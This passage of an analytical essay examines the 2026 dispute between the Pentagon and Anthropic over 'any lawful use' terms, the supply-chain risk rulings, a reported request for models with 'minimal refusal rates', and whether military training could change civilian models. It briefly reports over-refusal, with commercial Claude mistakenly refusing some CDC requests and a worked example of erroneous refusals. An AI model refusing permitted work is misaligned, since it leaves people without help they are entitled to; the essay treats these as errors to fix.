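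The Pentagon and the companies also agreed to exchange information. The Pentagon could give the companies test data for military tasks and brief them on its missions, partly to inform what the companies developed and released. The companies would report how well their models performed, predict risks and take part in simulated crises. This gives the military a way to influence development that ordinary customers lack. A developer that knows its model's score on a military test has a reason to raise that score, as speech researchers did on DARPA's tests.

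### What "any lawful use" permits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not the limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

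Under that wording, the supplier's policy no longer restricts what the military may do, which leaves only the law and any rules the Pentagon sets for itself. For example, American agencies have bought location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. A few analysts could never read billions of these records, but an AI system could turn them into a history of where each person goes. Anthropic argued that existing law was not written with this kind of analysis in mind.

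American law does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and careful testing, but the Pentagon can change it.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until the afternoon of 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI signed an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

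OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added stronger wording on surveillance on 2 March. It argued that its agreement had more safeguards than Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Listed uses only within Anthropic's policy | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
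| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Means of enforcement | Contract only; Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff |

OpenAI's surveillance clause is fairly strong because it covers purchased data, although the word "intentionally" could exempt information that the military collects by accident. The weapons clause adds much less, since it applies only where another rule already requires human control. OpenAI says later changes in law or policy would not loosen its contract, but the published extract gives a date only for the weapons directive.

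OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model. It argues that a model in a data centre cannot run a fully autonomous weapon, which would need a model on board. Keeping the model in a data centre would rule out using it in a drone that has to make decisions after losing its connection. It wouldn't by itself stop the model from choosing targets and sending them to a weapon that can fly to them on its own, so the safety software and staff would have to prevent that.

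### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon mainly argues that the elected government, not a software company, should decide how the country fights. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also worried that a supplier might withdraw its help during an operation. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. News reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

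Some critics of military AI share the concern about company power. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that private companies should not make wartime decisions that are the state's responsibility.

Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions. It argued that it understood the weaknesses of its own models, and that they were not yet reliable enough to kill people without human control. Crane makers state a maximum load for much the same reason. But this argument will weaken if models become more reliable.

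Anthropic's limit on surveillance is less about reliability and mostly about what a government should be allowed to do, so the Pentagon's appeal to democracy is stronger here. But under "any lawful use", the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to interpret old laws, often in secret, and voters can't easily object to a programme they don't know about. A vote in Congress on AI surveillance would have much more democratic authority than a clause in a purchasing contract.

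Even a strong case for letting the government set the rules is not enough to justify punishing a company that declines to sell under them. The courts had to decide what the government could legally do.

### Two designations and two rulings

The administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which let officials exclude suppliers that might, for instance, sabotage government systems. According to Lawfare, officials had publicly used these powers only once before, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. No American company was previously known to have received such a label.

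Hegseth's order also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond first, and that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition of a risk.

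Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Just after the designation, the Pentagon was still negotiating with the company and told it "we are very close here". The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models. But Lin's final order left the Pentagon free to replace Claude with another supplier's model (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

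On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The case concerns a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk, which covers the possibility that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. The majority decided that Anthropic did this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its good intentions made no difference.

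Anthropic replied that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority answered that the Pentagon could not use AI systems that stayed "trapped in amber". The Pentagon would need new versions, and Anthropic would train its own values into each one. AI models differ importantly in this way from a submarine reactor, whose builder can't change how it behaves by sending the Navy an update. A military that needs frequent new models depends on whatever norms the developer holds when it trains them.

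Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage" and so should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, not a company's open enforcement of its contract.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws and decisions. Congress gave the Washington court sole authority to review decisions under the 2018 law, and that court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it can't bar those contractors from using Claude for anything else.

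The courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public statements, while the appeals court concluded that it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. That refusal could explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from using it in unrelated work.

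Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

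### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

A model can refuse to help with a use that the contract permits, so a customer that wants "any lawful use" may also want the model trained differently. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract document that lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. The document defines these as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

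OpenAI said that this wording came from an early Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the final contract left it out. OpenAI had also written in February that it was not supplying the Pentagon with models that lacked safety training.

The Pentagon changed its account several times. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked "draft". A government lawyer first confirmed that this document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer took back the confirmation. A Pentagon official then suggested that the document might be a draft but couldn't explain why the department had released it. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version, and a spokesman said that no active contract with OpenAI contained the phrase.

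A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version of the contract with the same number as the disputed draft. OpenAI may have accepted the phrase, or the two sides may have removed the phrase but kept the draft's number for the final version. The contract of 27 February has the same heading about "Mission Models", but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

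The papers are good evidence that someone in the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused. They don't establish that OpenAI promised one. The Pentagon could settle the question by releasing the final text.

### Whether a military model would change civilian ones

A developer can make a military model without changing the civilian one by giving a copy of the base model different post-training. Anthropic's experience suggests that this separation can work. In 2025, when Claude Gov was already in use at the Pentagon, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Claude Gov's looser rules had not spread to the commercial model, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its partners to fix the problem.

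Military conversations are also less likely to become training data than the police video that Chinese firms reused for commercial products. Classified networks are designed to keep information from leaving, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. A developer might still use its military model to write or grade training examples for a civilian one. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that traits could pass between models this way, mainly when both come from the same base model.

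Methods could spread more easily than data. Suppose military analysts send the civilian model 1,000 requests, of which 950 are routine and 50 concern weapons or targets. The model refuses 40 of the 50 on purpose and 10 of the 950 by mistake. If the developer learns how to prevent the 10 mistakes, it can use the same method to improve the civilian model, and few people would object. Civilian users would have reason to worry only if the developer also made the civilian model answer some of the 40 requests it had refused on purpose.

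So far, military and civilian models seem to differ as their makers intended. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. But one request can't show a gradual change. A better test would be to send the same several hundred requests to every new civilian model from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. If refusals became less common only at the three companies that still supply the Pentagon, military work would be a plausible cause. If they became less common at all four, a better explanation would be competition for ordinary users, who dislike models that refuse harmless requests.

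### What each side could lose

By 2026, the Pentagon's agreement was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or an average of $25 million a quarter. That is about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and about 0.25 per cent of OpenAI's. These figures leave out later classified contracts and sales through other contractors, so total defence income is larger.

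The government could do far more damage through Anthropic's other customers. The company told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions. Even $1 billion would be five times the agreement's maximum value. A state can therefore have much more influence over a developer than its share of the developer's income suggests.

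The Pentagon had to replace software that contractors had built into its classified systems. On 6 March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products by 2 September, 180 days later. During the changeover, US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that The Intercept cites.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other models and would finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports his claim that the Maven system, which the software company Palantir now runs, had switched months earlier. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster.

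Michael had obvious reasons to describe the change as a success, and nobody outside the Pentagon has compared the systems' performance before and after it. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. But the official blamed the government platform, which didn't allow staff to build agents or connect the AI to their email, so this is not a fair comparison of the models.

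Replacing Claude seems to have taken about seven months of hard work, a one-time effort much smaller than replacing a reactor design. But if the military has no other supplier during those months, a usage limit can work like a veto. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on one model, whoever made it. Keeping several suppliers ready addresses that problem directly, without the government having to label any of them a security risk.

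### Whether the terms become a standard

Having several suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one company, but it doesn't give the companies more choice over terms. Hegseth's January order applies to every contract for AI services, and Google, OpenAI and xAI reached new agreements for classified networks after Anthropic refused. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms it gave OpenAI. Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

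The terms could also affect companies that do only some of their work for the military. Suppose a contractor employs 1,000 programmers, 200 of them on Pentagon projects. It may use Claude for the other 800 only if it can prove that it keeps the two groups' systems apart. If Claude is worth $1,000 a year more per programmer than the next best tool, the contractor gains $800,000 by keeping it. If the separation costs $1 million, it will drop Claude everywhere. Lawyers at Blank Rome have advised contractors to consider doing this, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

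This would change which model contractors buy but not necessarily how civilian models behave. A developer can agree to "any lawful use" by the Pentagon and still forbid the public to use its models for weapons, as OpenAI does. So although the phrase is becoming standard in American military contracts, its effect on other customers is much less certain. A later defence secretary could also withdraw the January order, and no model would need to be retrained.

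Governments may set other standards between themselves. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks contained this agreement.

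Such a promise would be weaker than Anthropic's limit unless it defined "involved". An officer who has ten seconds to approve each of a hundred targets is involved in each decision but can hardly check it. But if the Pentagon turned the promise into a detailed policy, it would also strengthen the weapons clause in OpenAI's contract, which applies wherever Pentagon policy requires human control.

### The four-part test in both directions

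The four-part test can be applied to the norm the military wants, a model that helps with anything lawful. Military customers came early to frontier AI, though after subscribers and programmers. Claude Gov's looser usage policy and OpenAI's contract clearly reflect their needs. The Pentagon is still paying OpenAI, Google and xAI, so it is too early to say whether any practice will outlast that income.

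Anthropic has lost the Pentagon as a customer, which makes it the better case to watch. If its later models for civilian agencies kept permissions that only the Pentagon had wanted, the military would have had a lasting influence. But Anthropic might also keep those permissions because other governments had come to want them, so it would need to be compared with a developer that had never worked for a military.

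The test can also be reversed by asking whether the companies' early limits survived once a powerful customer wanted them gone. Google dropped its pledge and OpenAI its ban at the mere prospect of military work. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, knowing it could lose far more than the contract. It told the court that giving them up would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Its founders still run the company, which probably helped the two limits survive.

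Anthropic could afford to refuse, however. Its annualised revenue more than tripled between February and May 2026, when the dispute was at its worst. Its stand may also have helped it attract staff and customers who dislike military AI, which would give it a continuing reason to keep the limits. Refusing would be much harder for a company that earned half its income from the Pentagon, but none of the four developers is close to that.
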